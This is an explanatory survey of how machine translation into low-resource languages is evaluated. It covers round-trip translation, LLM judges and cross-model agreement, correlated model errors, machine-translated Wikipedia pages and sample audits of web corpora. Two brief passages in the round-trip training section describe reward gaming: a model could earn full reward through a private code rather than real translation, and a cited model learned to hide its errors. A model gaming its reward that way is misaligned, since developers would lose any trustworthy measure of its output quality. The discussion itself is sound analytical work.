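Somers gave examples of round trips that make an acceptable translation look bad or a bad one look good. An instruction to select a link was translated into quite acceptable Italian but came back as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page." The phrase "tit for tat" became *melharuco para o tat* in Portuguese, which is meaningless (a *melharuco* is a kind of bird), but came back as a flawless "tit for tat". An exact match is the wrong thing to expect, since even two excellent human translators would not reproduce the original word for word.

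A technique that misleads on single sentences, as in these examples, might still work on average. To test this, Somers ran four texts of about 100 sentences through five free online systems and scored both the outward translation and the round trip with BLEU. The correlation between the two scores was −0.04. The round trip often scored higher than the outward translation, especially where the outward translation was poor. Somers attributed this to the systems translating word by word when they could not analyse a sentence, so that the return trip, also word by word, recovered the original vocabulary.

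The paper concluded that round trips are good for "absolutely nothing", but its evidence was more mixed. A second measure, the F-score, gave a correlation of 0.61, which Somers thought was still far too low to be useful. Somers also conceded that both measures reward matching words even when they are in a senseless order, and wanted to repeat the work with human ratings. *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation* (2020) reports that Aiken and Park reassessed the technique with human judgements in 2010 and found a significant positive correlation between the quality of round trips and of one-way translations.

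These findings are compatible if round trips are better at ranking systems than at checking sentences. Oksanen, reviewing later work, reports that when measures compared meaning instead of spelling, round-trip scores tracked human ratings well for whole systems but only weakly for individual sentences. A developer deciding which of five models to release can use scores for whole systems, but FEMA had one form to send out and would have needed reliable scores for individual sentences.

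### The revival

Two benchmarks from 2026 bring back the round trip to test large language models. Both replace chrF with an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. The judge only has to compare English with English, so it does not need to be proficient in the intermediate language.

Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge introduced the first, Lost in Translation, in April 2026 in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*. They argue that the usual multilingual tests mostly measure mathematics and factual recall, because models tend to reason in English whatever the question's language. Their benchmark sends 200 English texts through eight chains of four languages, such as Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, and back to English. The judge subtracts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, and a text passes if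 it keeps at least 80 of its 100 points.

In the main result, round-trip scores had a correlation of 0.94 with user ratings on LMArena, a website where people rate chatbots' answers. Two established multilingual tests had correlations of −0.09 and −0.26 with the same ratings. The 0.94 figure compares rankings of just six model configurations, which matched except for one neighbouring pair. That is unlikely to be luck (the researchers put the probability at 0.008), but the comparison used single round trips, without the long chains, and covered only Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Spanish, which all have plenty of checkers.

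The benchmark has no comparable user ratings to validate it for languages with little data. The best model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 97 percent of the time on chains of widely used languages but 59.2 percent on the African and South American chains, where the next best model managed 32 percent. This drop is probably real, because low scores were the ones Google's team trusted in 2022. But a failed chain doesn't show where the damage happened. When a text goes through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani and comes back ruined, either the Quechua or the Guarani step could have caused it.

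Skorobogat and colleagues tested Somers's objection with another 60 texts full of idioms, ambiguous words and awkward syntax. The models ranked in much the same order as before. The stronger models often kept an awkward intermediate phrase awkward on the way back, because their instructions were to translate faithfully. Faithful back-translation is an improvement on a system that silently repairs its own mistakes, and it would help expose clumsy grammar. It would not expose a word-for-word Portuguese translation of "tit for tat", because the most faithful translation back into English is the original idiom. The similar rankings also don't establish that either set of round-trip scores reflects the quality of the intermediate translations.

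*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, August 2026) is more careful about several of these points. It translates 100 English sentences into 29 languages, including Fijian, Kinyarwanda and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan. It tests one language at a time, so a failure can be traced to a particular language. The return translation is a separate request, so the model cannot refer back to the original. For almost every sentence, the researchers wrote down the meaning that the round trip has to preserve. "Raining cats and dogs" gets full marks if it returns as "raining heavily", where chrF would have given it a very low score.

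Three models from different providers do the judging, and the researchers compared their grades with those of three human annotators. This check supports only the last step of the test, the comparison between two English texts, and does not cover the quality of the Fijian. Burkert and colleagues also acknowledge that a round trip mixes the quality of the outward and return translations. M-GATE is still useful for showing where models are weak. Scores correlated strongly (0.86) with a language's share of the web text that models commonly train on, and the penalty for languages with little text has been shrinking with successive model releases.

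The other half of M-GATE suggests why translating back into English may hide errors. In it, models judge whether individual sentences in the 30 languages contain grammatical errors. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.36, and the models leaned towards accepting faulty sentences. Linguists chose these sentences because models found them hard, so the result overstates how bad models are on ordinary text. But a model that accepts broken Fijian as correct may also translate its own broken Fijian into smooth English, and the judges would see only the English.

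### Training on the round trip

If a round trip can measure translation quality, it can also be used to train a model, which is attractive for languages with few translated sentences to learn from. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (Attia and Fikri, January 2026) tried this with two small versions of Meta's model and six languages: Central Aymara, Wolof, Dyula, Friulian, Bhojpuri and Russian.

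The model translates an English sentence into one of these languages several times, then translates each attempt back several times. Each back-translation earns a reward based on its similarity to the original, measured by chrF++, a variant of chrF that also counts matching words and word pairs. Training then makes the attempts that score above their group's average more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The rewards apply to the translations back into English, but the translations out of English improved too, presumably because the same network does both. The researchers had human translations of the roughly 6,000 training sentences but withheld them.

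They then compared outward translations of other sentences with human reference translations. Scores rose in all six languages and for both model sizes. The smaller model went from 18.0 to 22.5 in Dyula, a West African language, and from 24.4 to 28.1 in Central Aymara, but only from 43.1 to 44.0 in Bhojpuri. The gains came from English text alone, though the scores for Dyula and Aymara are still low. An older method, in which the existing model makes artificial sentence pairs from text in the target language, did about as well on average.

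The reward doesn't measure the intermediate translation, so the model would earn just as much if its supposed Wolof were a private code that only it could turn back into English. To check for this, Attia and Fikri went beyond the comparison with human references and scored the outward translations with Goldfish, a family of small language models each trained on a single language, to see whether the text had become more like normal writing. It had in five of the six languages, clearly in Dyula and slightly in the others, but it became marginally less normal in Bhojpuri. They also read sample outputs and found them more fluent and closer in meaning.

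These checks make it unlikely that the models had drifted into gibberish, but they are much weaker at detecting confusions between words such as "lion" and "alligator". Goldfish is not given the English source, and a sentence about an alligator is as normal as one about a lion. The comparison with references would count the wrong animal only as a few mismatched letters, which small improvements elsewhere in the sentence could easily outweigh. Neither measure counts confused words, so the results don't show whether training on round trips makes such confusions rarer or just more consistent. This is worth checking because, in Oksanen's experiment, a model trained to reproduce English manuals became better at hiding errors.

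The better of the two controls also requires human reference translations, which the languages that most need this method lack. For those languages, a developer would have only the round-trip score and, if enough text exists to train a fluency model, the fluency check. The round-trip score would no longer be much use as a test, because the model would have been trained to improve it.

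## Models checking one another in low-resource languages

Round-trip translation usually relies on one system to check its own work. A developer with several models can instead use cross-model agreement, giving them all the same task and keeping the answers they share. This agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct when the models' errors are more correlated.

### A Bangla dataset labelled by three models

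Hasan, Rain and colleagues (2026), in *BETA-Labeling for Multilingual Dataset Construction in Low-Resource IR*, relied on agreement to build a dataset for testing search systems in Bangla. They collected 6,908 passages, of which 3,822 came from literature (idioms, poems, drama) and 3,086 described food, dress and traditions around the world. They chose these passages because much of their meaning is implied, which makes them hard to label correctly.

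Three models from different companies, GPT-4.1, Gemini-3 and LLaMA-3.3, each labelled every passage without seeing the others' answers. A filter gave lower priority to labels that matched a passage's keywords but missed its intent. Each passage then received the majority label, and people checked the quality of the results. The researchers kept the disputed passages for analysis.

The project treated agreement between models as a sign of confidence and not as proof, which is sensible. But it gives no figures for how often the models agreed, or how often the human check overturned a majority, so it doesn't show how reliable the agreed labels were. The project expected models with different designs and training data to share fewer errors. If that is wrong, a majority vote can overrule a correct answer. For example, the Bangla idiom *chokher bali* literally means "sand in the eye" but refers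 to a person who is a constant irritation. If two of the models took it literally, they would outvote a third that knew the idiom.

Hasan and colleagues considered the Bangla dataset too large for people to label in full, but at two minutes a passage, one reader could label it all in about six working weeks. Bangla has more than 200 million speakers, so the shortage was of money or time more than of qualified checkers.

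In a second experiment, the team had smaller models translate the passages between Bangla, English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian. When GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite translated the literary passages from Bangla into Arabic, both scored 36 out of 100 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. They scored 79 and 78 when translating into English. The researchers interpreted such patterns as a shared bias. However, both models scored below 40 into Arabic from every source language, including English, so the similarity measure may handle Arabic badly, which could make both models appear to fail together.

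### What agreement is worth

Suppose two models each mislabel 30 percent of passages, and every passage has one right label and ten wrong ones.

If their errors are independent, both models are right on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent of passages and both are wrong on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent. If the wrong answers are spread evenly over the ten wrong labels, the two models will pick the same one in a tenth of those cases, or 0.9 percent of all passages. The share of agreed answers that are right is therefore:

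0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.009) = 0.98

Adding a second model has produced a set of labels that are 98 percent correct from models that are each 70 percent correct.

Now suppose the errors are correlated, so that both models are wrong on 20 percent of passages. Each is still wrong on 30 percent overall, so each is wrong alone on 10 percent. That leaves 100 − 20 − 10 − 10 = 60 percent on which both are right. If they give the same wrong label in 60 percent of their shared failures, they agree on a wrong answer for 0.6 × 0.2 = 12 percent of all passages:

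0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.12) = 0.83

About 17 percent of the agreed labels are now wrong, up from 2 percent, although neither model has become less accurate. The models also agree more often, on 72 percent of passages instead of 50, so someone who saw only the agreement rate would probably trust the second pair more. Without some known answers, no one can tell whether models agree because they are accurate or because they are alike.

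The figures are worse for yes-or-no verdicts, such as whether a translation is acceptable. Such a verdict can be wrong in only one way, so models that are wrong on the same item always agree. When they agree, the verdict is right 84 percent of the time if the models' errors are independent and 75 percent of the time in the correlated case, which is hardly better than asking one model.

### How correlated the errors are

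The 60 percent figure is realistic for some tests. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, this happened 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if models chose randomly among the wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance. If the example above used 42 percent instead of 60, answers the models agreed on would be right 88 percent of the time.

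Models from the same company, or built on the same architecture, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. Choosing models from different companies is therefore weak protection against shared errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99 percent of the questions they both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

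Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called CAPA to separate similarity from accuracy. It compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 0 means no more agreement than independent models would show, and 1 is the maximum. In the correlated example, observed agreement is 72 percent and expected agreement is the 49.9 percent from the independent case, which gives a CAPA of 0.44. The full version also uses the probability a model assigns to each answer, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers still count as similar. Goel and colleagues grouped 130 models by accuracy, compared those from different developers within each group, and found that more accurate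 models made more similar mistakes.

More recent models show the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better response in each of 400 pairs. The three were right 92 percent of the time on average, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The worked example uses a correlation of 0.52, so it doesn't exaggerate the problem.

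A formula from survey statistics turns such correlations into an "effective" number of independent judges. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

By this measure, the three leading models were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from smaller open models, with a correlation of only 0.21, were equivalent to 3.5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports 2.2 for nine models from seven families. The correlation in that panel was 0.39, and at that level adding similar judges can never bring the total above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6 independent judges.

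The effective number measures redundancy, not accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues added five weak models to six leading ones, the effective number doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3 percent against 68.0. Adding weak but different judges can help, though it's hard to know in advance when it will.

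Kohli also measured how often the nine judges were right when they all agreed. The judges had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and an answer counted as right if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 290 of them, or 91 percent. If the judges had been independent and equally accurate, their unanimous answers would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. The sample deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so unanimous panels may do better on more ordinary material. Across all 1,000 items, the panel was right 72 percent of the time, and its best single member did almost as well.

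### LLM judges as languages get rarer

These studies measured correlation on standard English tests. For low-resource languages, most of the evidence is about how well individual LLM judges perform, and it is not encouraging.

An early benchmark, *MM-EVAL* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024), included a test in 122 languages. Judge models scored human-translated reading exercises and scrambled versions in which the passage, question and answers came from different exercises. The gap between the two scores narrowed in rarer languages, because the judges marked good exercises down and bad ones up. One judge, Prometheus 2, gave a sound exercise 5 points in English and 1 in Malayalam, where it described the question as "disconnected from the passage". It gave a scrambled exercise 1 point in English and 5 in Amharic, where it praised how well the passage supported the question.

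Those judges are far weaker than current models, which may no longer make such crude mistakes. Middling scores are still worth looking out for, because a project leader who sees a 3 for every Amharic text might conclude that the texts are mediocre when the judge can't read Amharic.

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested whether five models gave the same verdict on the same answer in different languages. Across 25 languages and five tasks, the average Fleiss' kappa was about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Consistency was worst in low-resource languages. When one model judged mathematics answers, its Telugu and English verdicts agreed almost no more often than expected by chance (kappa of 0.002). Larger models and models trained specifically for many languages were not reliably more consistent.

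The average kappa of 0.3 makes some judges look worse than they were. Every answer in the test was correct, so a good judge would approve nearly all of them, and kappa can be low when almost every verdict is the same. GPT-3.5 approved 97.7 percent of the reading-comprehension answers and had a kappa of 0.14, but this works out to matching verdicts about 96 percent of the time. Other results were plainly bad, such as Llama 3.3 approving only 54 percent of the correct translations. With only correct answers, the test could not show whether any judge would catch a wrong one.

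Fu and Liu recommended a majority vote of three open models for people who don't know which judge to trust. On reading comprehension, the vote had a kappa of 0.32, compared with 0.07 for the worst member and 0.36 for the best. Voting is a reasonable way to guard against choosing a poor judge, although a small test in the target language could identify the best one directly.

Researchers often don't test an LLM judge in the language it will grade. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (Doğruöz et al., 2026) reviewed 33 papers that used LLM judges for several languages or for low-resource ones. Fifteen relied on a single family of models. Most compared the judge with human ratings or known answers in at least one language, but some left out languages the judge was used for. One team built a judge of dialogue in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese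 and compared it with human ratings only in English. Three papers used LLM judges to grade output in low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yorùbá, without any human check. None of the 33 papers covered an Indigenous American or Pacific Island language.

Where researchers compared model judges with people, agreement varied by language. One study in the review found that agreement dropped particularly for Odia and Bengali (Bangla). A human check with published results would therefore have been especially useful for the Bangla search dataset.

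### Nine evaluators and 41,412 directions

In *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data*, Ibrahim, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test of reference-free evaluation to find out which automatic evaluators could filter bad translations out of huge collections of web text. They tested nine evaluators, some purpose-built quality estimators and others LLM judges, on the professional translations that Meta had commissioned. These cover 204 language varieties, which gives 41,412 translation directions (204 × 203). The evaluators scored each translation from 0 to 1. Since the translations were good, a reliable evaluator should have scored them close to 1.

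No evaluator was reliable in every translation direction. ReMedy scored highest in 39.5 percent of directions, but its overall average was only 0.55. MetricX had the best average, 0.62, but led in only 21 percent of directions. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, ranked near the top most consistently and beat two larger versions of itself. It did so when scoring 32 translations at a time, and it lost this advantage when the researchers gave it smaller batches.

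Combining the evaluators lowered the scores. A plain average of all nine scored 0.46, the median 0.48, and an average weighted towards the stronger evaluators 0.50. Ibrahim and colleagues concluded that naive ensembles dilute the strong evaluators, and recommended choosing the best single evaluator for each direction.

The plain average of the nine evaluators had to score 0.463, because that is the mean of their individual averages. Since all the translations were good, the test also favors evaluators that give high scores, and a program that gave every sentence a 1 would have won in all 41,412 directions. The researchers acknowledge that high scores here do not guarantee that an evaluator will reject bad translations. The test therefore doesn't show whether an ensemble would catch more errors than its best member.

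It is much better evidence of where evaluators fail. In 7,562 translation directions, 18 percent of the total, even the best evaluator gave professional translations an average score below 0.5. A filter with a 0.5 cut-off would probably discard a lot of good text in those languages, which have little of it to begin with.

An evaluator's proficiency in the target language mattered more than its proficiency in the source. Where an evaluator's documentation listed only one of the two languages, Qwen3-4B averaged 0.65 when that language was the target and 0.41 when it was the source. This is a problem for translation from English into a rare language, because the text to be judged is in the evaluator's weaker language.

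Choosing an evaluator for each translation direction also requires good translations to test it on. Meta's collection provides them for 204 varieties, but most of the thousand languages in Google's project have none. For those languages, a developer would have to guess which evaluator to use.

### Why models share mistakes

Models from competing companies can learn the same wrong word in a rare language, partly because there is so little text to train them on. Some of that text is itself machine translation, so the mistake may have started with an earlier system.

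Models may also interpret other languages through English. Son and colleagues told their judges to write out their reasoning in English whatever the language of the text, because earlier work suggested that this gave the best results. If judges interpret a sentence through English, they could all lose distinctions that English doesn't make. Three judges might each read the mistaken inclusive "we" in a draft of Luke as a plain "us" and approve it, just as a careless back-translation would hide the error from a consultant.

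This explanation is plausible but hard to distinguish from the first. Fu and Liu found that verdicts in Spanish and German were among the closest to those in English, which would make sense if judges work through English. But these languages also resemble English and have plenty of training text.

A third cause is that judges favour output like their own. A judge will mark a mistake as correct if it would have made the same mistake itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the judge's own company.

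The preference extends to models that resemble the judge. Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade 39 models without access to the right answers, and the scores rose with similarity to the judge even after controlling for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model right 71 percent of the time and a large Llama model right 67 percent of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent. This bias is hard to avoid in a rare language because, as Doğruöz and colleagues point out, only a few models may cover the language. The model that wrote a translation may be one of only two or three that can grade it.

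It is still uncertain whether models' errors are more correlated in low-resource languages than in English. Weaker models share fewer mistakes on English tests, and all models are weaker in a rare language, so their errors there might be more varied. But models also learn a rare language from much of the same small body of text, which tends to make their errors more alike. Agreement between models could therefore be stronger or weaker evidence of accuracy in Dzongkha than in English, and only a test with qualified checkers would show which. In one such test, on Galen's Greek, three models failed on the same passages.

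### What an expert should see first

Disagreement is more useful than agreement, because when two models give different answers, at least one must be wrong. In the correlated example, the models disagree on 28 percent of passages, and each model is right on only 36 percent of those. An expert who read only this 28 percent would find 60 percent of either model's errors. The expert would never see the remaining errors, which are in passages where the models agree.

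Kohli's results allow the same calculation with real judges. The panel split on 681 items, and its majority was right on about 430 of them, or 63 percent. An expert who read every split item would have found about 251 of the panel's 280 errors, but would have had to read two-thirds of the dataset. An expert with less time could start with the most evenly divided votes. If the models barely know a language, they might disagree about nearly everything, and the method would hardly narrow the search.

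To find the shared errors, the expert also has to read a random sample of the passages on which the models agree. In a sample of 60, the expert would expect to find about one error if the models' mistakes were independent, and about ten if they were as correlated as in the example, so an afternoon's reading could show whether the project can rely on agreement in that language. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted answers to measure shared mistakes before relying on a panel's votes. In some of their experiments, they used just 100 labelled examples to choose a voting method.

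## Small Wikipedias, web text and audits of a few sentences

An expert can test the output of a panel of models by reading random passages, and the same method works just as well on text that is already public. Small-language editions of Wikipedia need this check because people can publish machine translations there in languages they don't know.

About 60,000 people speak Greenlandic, but only one or two Greenlanders wrote for the Greenlandic Wikipedia over two decades. On 12 September 2025, Wikimedia's Language Committee accepted a proposal to close it. According to the committee's statement, reproduced in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, most of the articles were short or unintelligible. Experimental Greenlandic translation programs, and later tools such as Google Translate, had frequently produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language.

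The Greenlandic Wikipedia's only active administrator was a qualified checker, with academic expertise in the language, and had been finding and deleting the machine-written pages. But almost nobody else was writing good articles to replace them. The committee cited the risk of harm to the language and said any remaining content should move to the Incubator, where Wikimedia keeps trial editions.

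Larger editions have more people to notice such problems. The Open Knowledge Association, a non-profit, pays translators to move Wikipedia articles between languages with the help of chatbots. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reports that an editor, Ilyas Lebleu, checked the first few translations on a list and found that some had swapped sources or unsourced sentences. An article on the 1879 French Senate election had paragraphs based on unrelated material. Editors agreed to block any of the association's translators who failed verification again after four warnings in six months. The association added a second language model to compare each draft with its source, which will help less if the two models make the same mistakes.

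The share of machine-written text in small editions is harder to determine. In a September 2025 investigation for MIT Technology Review, Jacob Judah reported that volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40 to 60 percent of articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also examined the Inuktitut edition and estimated that more than two-thirds of pages longer than several sentences contained machine-translated portions. That edition had only 449 articles and 32 active users, according to figures published in 2023, so one Inuktitut reader could probably have checked every article in a few weeks.

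### How the pages become training data

Developers value Wikipedia because it is free, already sorted by language and known for careful moderation. In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024) tested whether the smaller editions deserve that reputation. They could not feasibly ask native speakers to review more than 340 editions, so they ran every edition except English through filters normally used on messy web text. One filter removed characters from the wrong script, and two others removed exact and near duplicates.

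The filters removed 29 percent of all articles and 12 percent of the text. Most of these articles were near duplicates, such as pages about regions that differ only in name, population and area. The edition in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, lost 80 percent of its 6.1 million articles. An earlier estimate based on account records had attributed 99 percent of that edition to bots. The Yorùbá edition lost almost 60 percent of its 33,819 articles as exact duplicates, many of which contained only the word *Ìtokasí* ("Reference"). An edition's size did not reliably predict its quality, since 113 editions in the least-resourced languages ended up in the best of four quality tiers.

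These counts measure repetition and stray characters, not whether the text makes sense. An Assamese article on Alexander Fleming stood out because most of it was still in English. If a translation tool had turned that English into bad Assamese, the filters would probably have let the article through. They would also miss nonsense like the Greenlandic text if every page were different.

There is good evidence that such pages end up in training data. Tatariya and colleagues think that the unfiltered Cebuano edition went into multilingual BERT, an influential early language model. When they tried training a DeepSeek model further on Wikipedia, it predicted the text so well from the start that they concluded the text had been in its training data. In *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, Signoroni and Rychlý (2026) studied Lombard, which about 3.5 million people speak in northern Italy and southern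 Switzerland. They sampled 100 Lombard texts from CulturaX, a large collection of web text for training language models, and found that 93 were boilerplate. Almost all of these were bot-generated Wikipedia stubs about towns and public transport stations.

Those stubs also gave a false picture of the language. An automatic classifier labelled 98 percent of the CulturaX sample as Eastern Lombard, which is almost absent from the other collections. A developer who wanted Eastern Lombard data would be misled by this figure unless someone read the texts.

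The effect on models is less clear. Tatariya and colleagues trained small models in 50 languages, once on raw Wikipedia text and once on filtered text, and tested them on sorting sentences by topic. Most scores changed by no more than 5 points out of 100. Cebuano improved by 12 percent after losing most of its articles. Acehnese, an Indonesian language with only 13,000 articles before filtering, got worse by a similar amount, though it improved when the researchers adapted an existing multilingual model instead of training a new one. Bot-written stubs therefore seem mostly useless to a model and only sometimes harmful. But a model can recognise the topic of a badly written sentence, so this test would not show whether the models had learned bad grammar.

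Bad Wikipedia pages may also affect which other pages developers collect, because developers sort web text by language with automatic identifiers, many of which were trained on Wikipedia. An identifier trained on machine-written Greenlandic may accept similar machine-written text as Greenlandic. Tatariya and colleagues avoided filtering pages with a language identifier because most identifiers that cover all of Wikipedia's languages had been trained on the same pages the team wanted to check.

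A translation system's mistake could therefore plausibly reach Wikipedia, enter a training collection and reappear in the next system. None of these studies traces a single mistake through the whole feedback loop, so they don't show how often this happens.

### One hundred lines per language

Researchers could have found many of these problems earlier by reading a few lines of the data. Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021), in *Quality at a Glance*, did this for 205 language samples from five widely used web collections. Two, OSCAR and mC4, contain text in single languages. The other three, CCAligned, ParaCrawl and WikiMatrix, pair sentences that are supposed to be translations of each other.

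The researchers took 100 random lines per language, or every line if there were fewer than 100. They recruited 51 volunteers who together knew about 70 languages well. One person labelled each line. Usable lines could be natural sentences, correct but very short phrases, or correct boilerplate such as "Reference number: 13634". Unusable lines were wrong translations, text in the wrong language, or not language at all.

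| Collection | Languages audited | Usable, counting each language equally | Usable, weighting languages by size | Languages less than half usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 65 | 29% | 54% | 44 |
| ParaCrawl | 21 | 76% | 83% | 4 |
| WikiMatrix | 20 | 24% | 51% | 19 |
| OSCAR | 51 | 87% | 99% | 11 |
| mC4 | 48 | 72% | 93% | 9 |

Of the 205 samples, 87 were less than half usable, and 15 had no usable lines. Much of the text labeled Hawaiian in mC4 was Twi, a language spoken in Ghana.

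The difference between the two averages helps explain why few people had reported the problem. More than 63 percent of the lines in mC4 are in its eight largest languages, where the text is nearly perfect, so someone who sampled the whole collection would have concluded that it was fine. An auditor has to sample each language separately to find the faults in the small ones.

Some of the wrong translations looked right. One English sentence naming Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK was paired with a Dutch sentence naming Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands. A model trained on such pairs could learn to replace facts with others of the same kind. Someone who can't read Dutch can still see that the names differ, and Kreutzer and colleagues argue that people who don't know a language can do much of the checking. They can compare numbers, check the script or search for the sentence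 online, since the page it came from often identifies the language. Checking a set of 100 lines took from under two minutes to about two hours.

To test this, people who did not know a language relabelled lines that a proficient speaker had already judged. Across ten languages from CCAligned, they agreed with the speaker on whether a line was usable 79 percent of the time on average, compared with about 67 percent for always giving the more common answer. Agreement was highest for Bambara, a West African language, at 96 percent, but only 6 percent of the Bambara lines were usable, so rejecting every line would have matched the speaker 94 percent of the time. For Turkish, where 45 percent of the lines were usable, the non-speaker agreed with the speaker 64 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for rejecting every line.

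People who don't know a language can therefore tell that a collection is mostly rubbish, which is often what a developer needs to know before training on it. They are much less able to pick out the good lines in a mixed collection. Software had trouble with this too. Filtering the worst CCAligned samples with a strong automatic language identifier raised the median share of usable lines from 14 to 44 percent, but discarded more than three-quarters of the good lines.

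The audit was also lenient. The researchers wanted an upper bound on quality, so they told volunteers to overlook translation mistakes if most of the meaning came through. They had no category for sentences in the right language that sound unnatural, and they did not estimate how much of the text was machine-generated. A fluent machine-translated page would probably have counted as usable.

### Newer audits

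In *MameLoshnLM*, Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026) measured machine translation in the Yiddish part of mC4. They classified all of its roughly 144,000 pages, mainly by source. A Yiddish page that was one of many automatically generated language versions of a site was probably machine-translated. The researchers also ran a second language identifier over all the pages and inspected hundreds of websites and sampled pages by hand.

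Only 42.2 percent of the pages came from known Yiddish sources. At least 29.8 percent appeared to be machine-translated, and 21.9 percent were in Hebrew, which uses the same alphabet. The rest were fragments, mixed-language pages and small sources that the researchers had not catalogued. Much of this check required no Yiddish because the pages could be identified from their web addresses. A web address doesn't reveal every translated page, however, so the machine-translated share could be higher.

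Katz and colleagues then trained a model on 915 million words from sources they trusted, mostly digitised books. They found its Yiddish more natural than that of general-purpose models, whose output was often too close to German and read like a translation. This fits the idea that machine-translated training text leaves traces in models' output, but it doesn't prove it, because the new model was also trained on far more Yiddish.

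Kreutzer and colleagues found that about 13 percent of the Lombard–English sentence pairs they checked from WikiMatrix were usable. Signoroni and Rychlý found an even lower share in NLLB, a very large collection of web-mined translations that lists more than 8.7 million Lombard–English pairs. Only one of the 100 pairs they checked was usable. The 95 percent confidence interval for the usable share of all NLLB's Lombard–English pairs runs from almost zero to about 5.4 percent, so probably fewer than 480,000 are usable, and perhaps only a few thousand.

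Some researchers use such pairs to grade translation systems. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) took its reference translations for Fongbe, a language of Benin, from NLLB, and those for Hausa from a similar collection. A check of 50 pairs gave an average quality of 2.94 out of 5 and found severe problems in 6 percent. If a reference is wrong, a system loses points for translating the sentence correctly. The study scored 10,000 sentences instead of 500, which makes the average score more stable but doesn't remove this error.

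Professional translations also need checking. For *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025), native speakers of Asante Twi, Japanese, Jinghpaw and South Azerbaijani reviewed part of FLORES+, the current version of the test sentences that Meta commissioned. They gave a correct sentence 3 points, one with a minor error 2, one with a major error 1 and one with a critical error 0. The highly technical source sentences made the work slow, so the researchers limited it to the first 50, which may not be typical of the rest.

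*HPLT 3.0* (2025), which presents another large web collection, gives confidence intervals for its own audit. Native or fluent speakers inspected an average of 348 random documents in each of 23 languages. In most of these languages, few documents were in the wrong language. In the Bosnian set, however, between 66 and 75 percent were, mostly because the text was Serbian.

The makers chose the 23 languages partly by which annotators were available, and most are widely spoken. When Signoroni and Rychlý sampled the Lombard part of the same collection, only 12 of 100 texts were correct, and most of the rest were in other languages. So a good result in languages with many readers is weak evidence about text quality in languages with few, which is where a developer most needs to know it.

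### What a clean sample proves

Suppose an expert reads 100 random sentences and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 100 times. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set that chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p = 0.0295

The expert can therefore be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 3 percent. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of sentences checked, so lowering it to 1 percent takes about 300 error-free sentences, and lowering it to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000.

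A random sample of 100 lines estimates the error rate about as precisely in a collection of 8 million sentences as in one of 10,000. Kreutzer and colleagues read at most 0.002 percent of the sentences in any of the five collections, but that small share does little to weaken their estimates. An error rate of 3 percent, however, means 300 bad sentences in a collection of 10,000 and 240,000 in one of 8 million.

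Small samples reliably expose common faults but can easily miss rare ones. If 30 percent of pages are machine translations, as in the Yiddish data, a reader who can recognise them has a 97 percent chance of finding at least one in ten random pages. If 1 percent of sentences contain a critical error, an expert who reads 100 of them has a 37 percent chance of seeing none. A sample of 100 sentences may therefore be enough to reject a training collection, but it is far too small to approve a translation of medical instructions.

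### Combining an expert with an automatic judge

An automatic judge can read every sentence, but it makes mistakes. An expert makes fewer but can read only a small sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a way to combine the two. It starts with the judge's average over everything and adds the average correction that the expert makes on a random sample:

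estimated error rate = share flagged by the judge + (missed errors − false alarms) ÷ sentences checked by the expert

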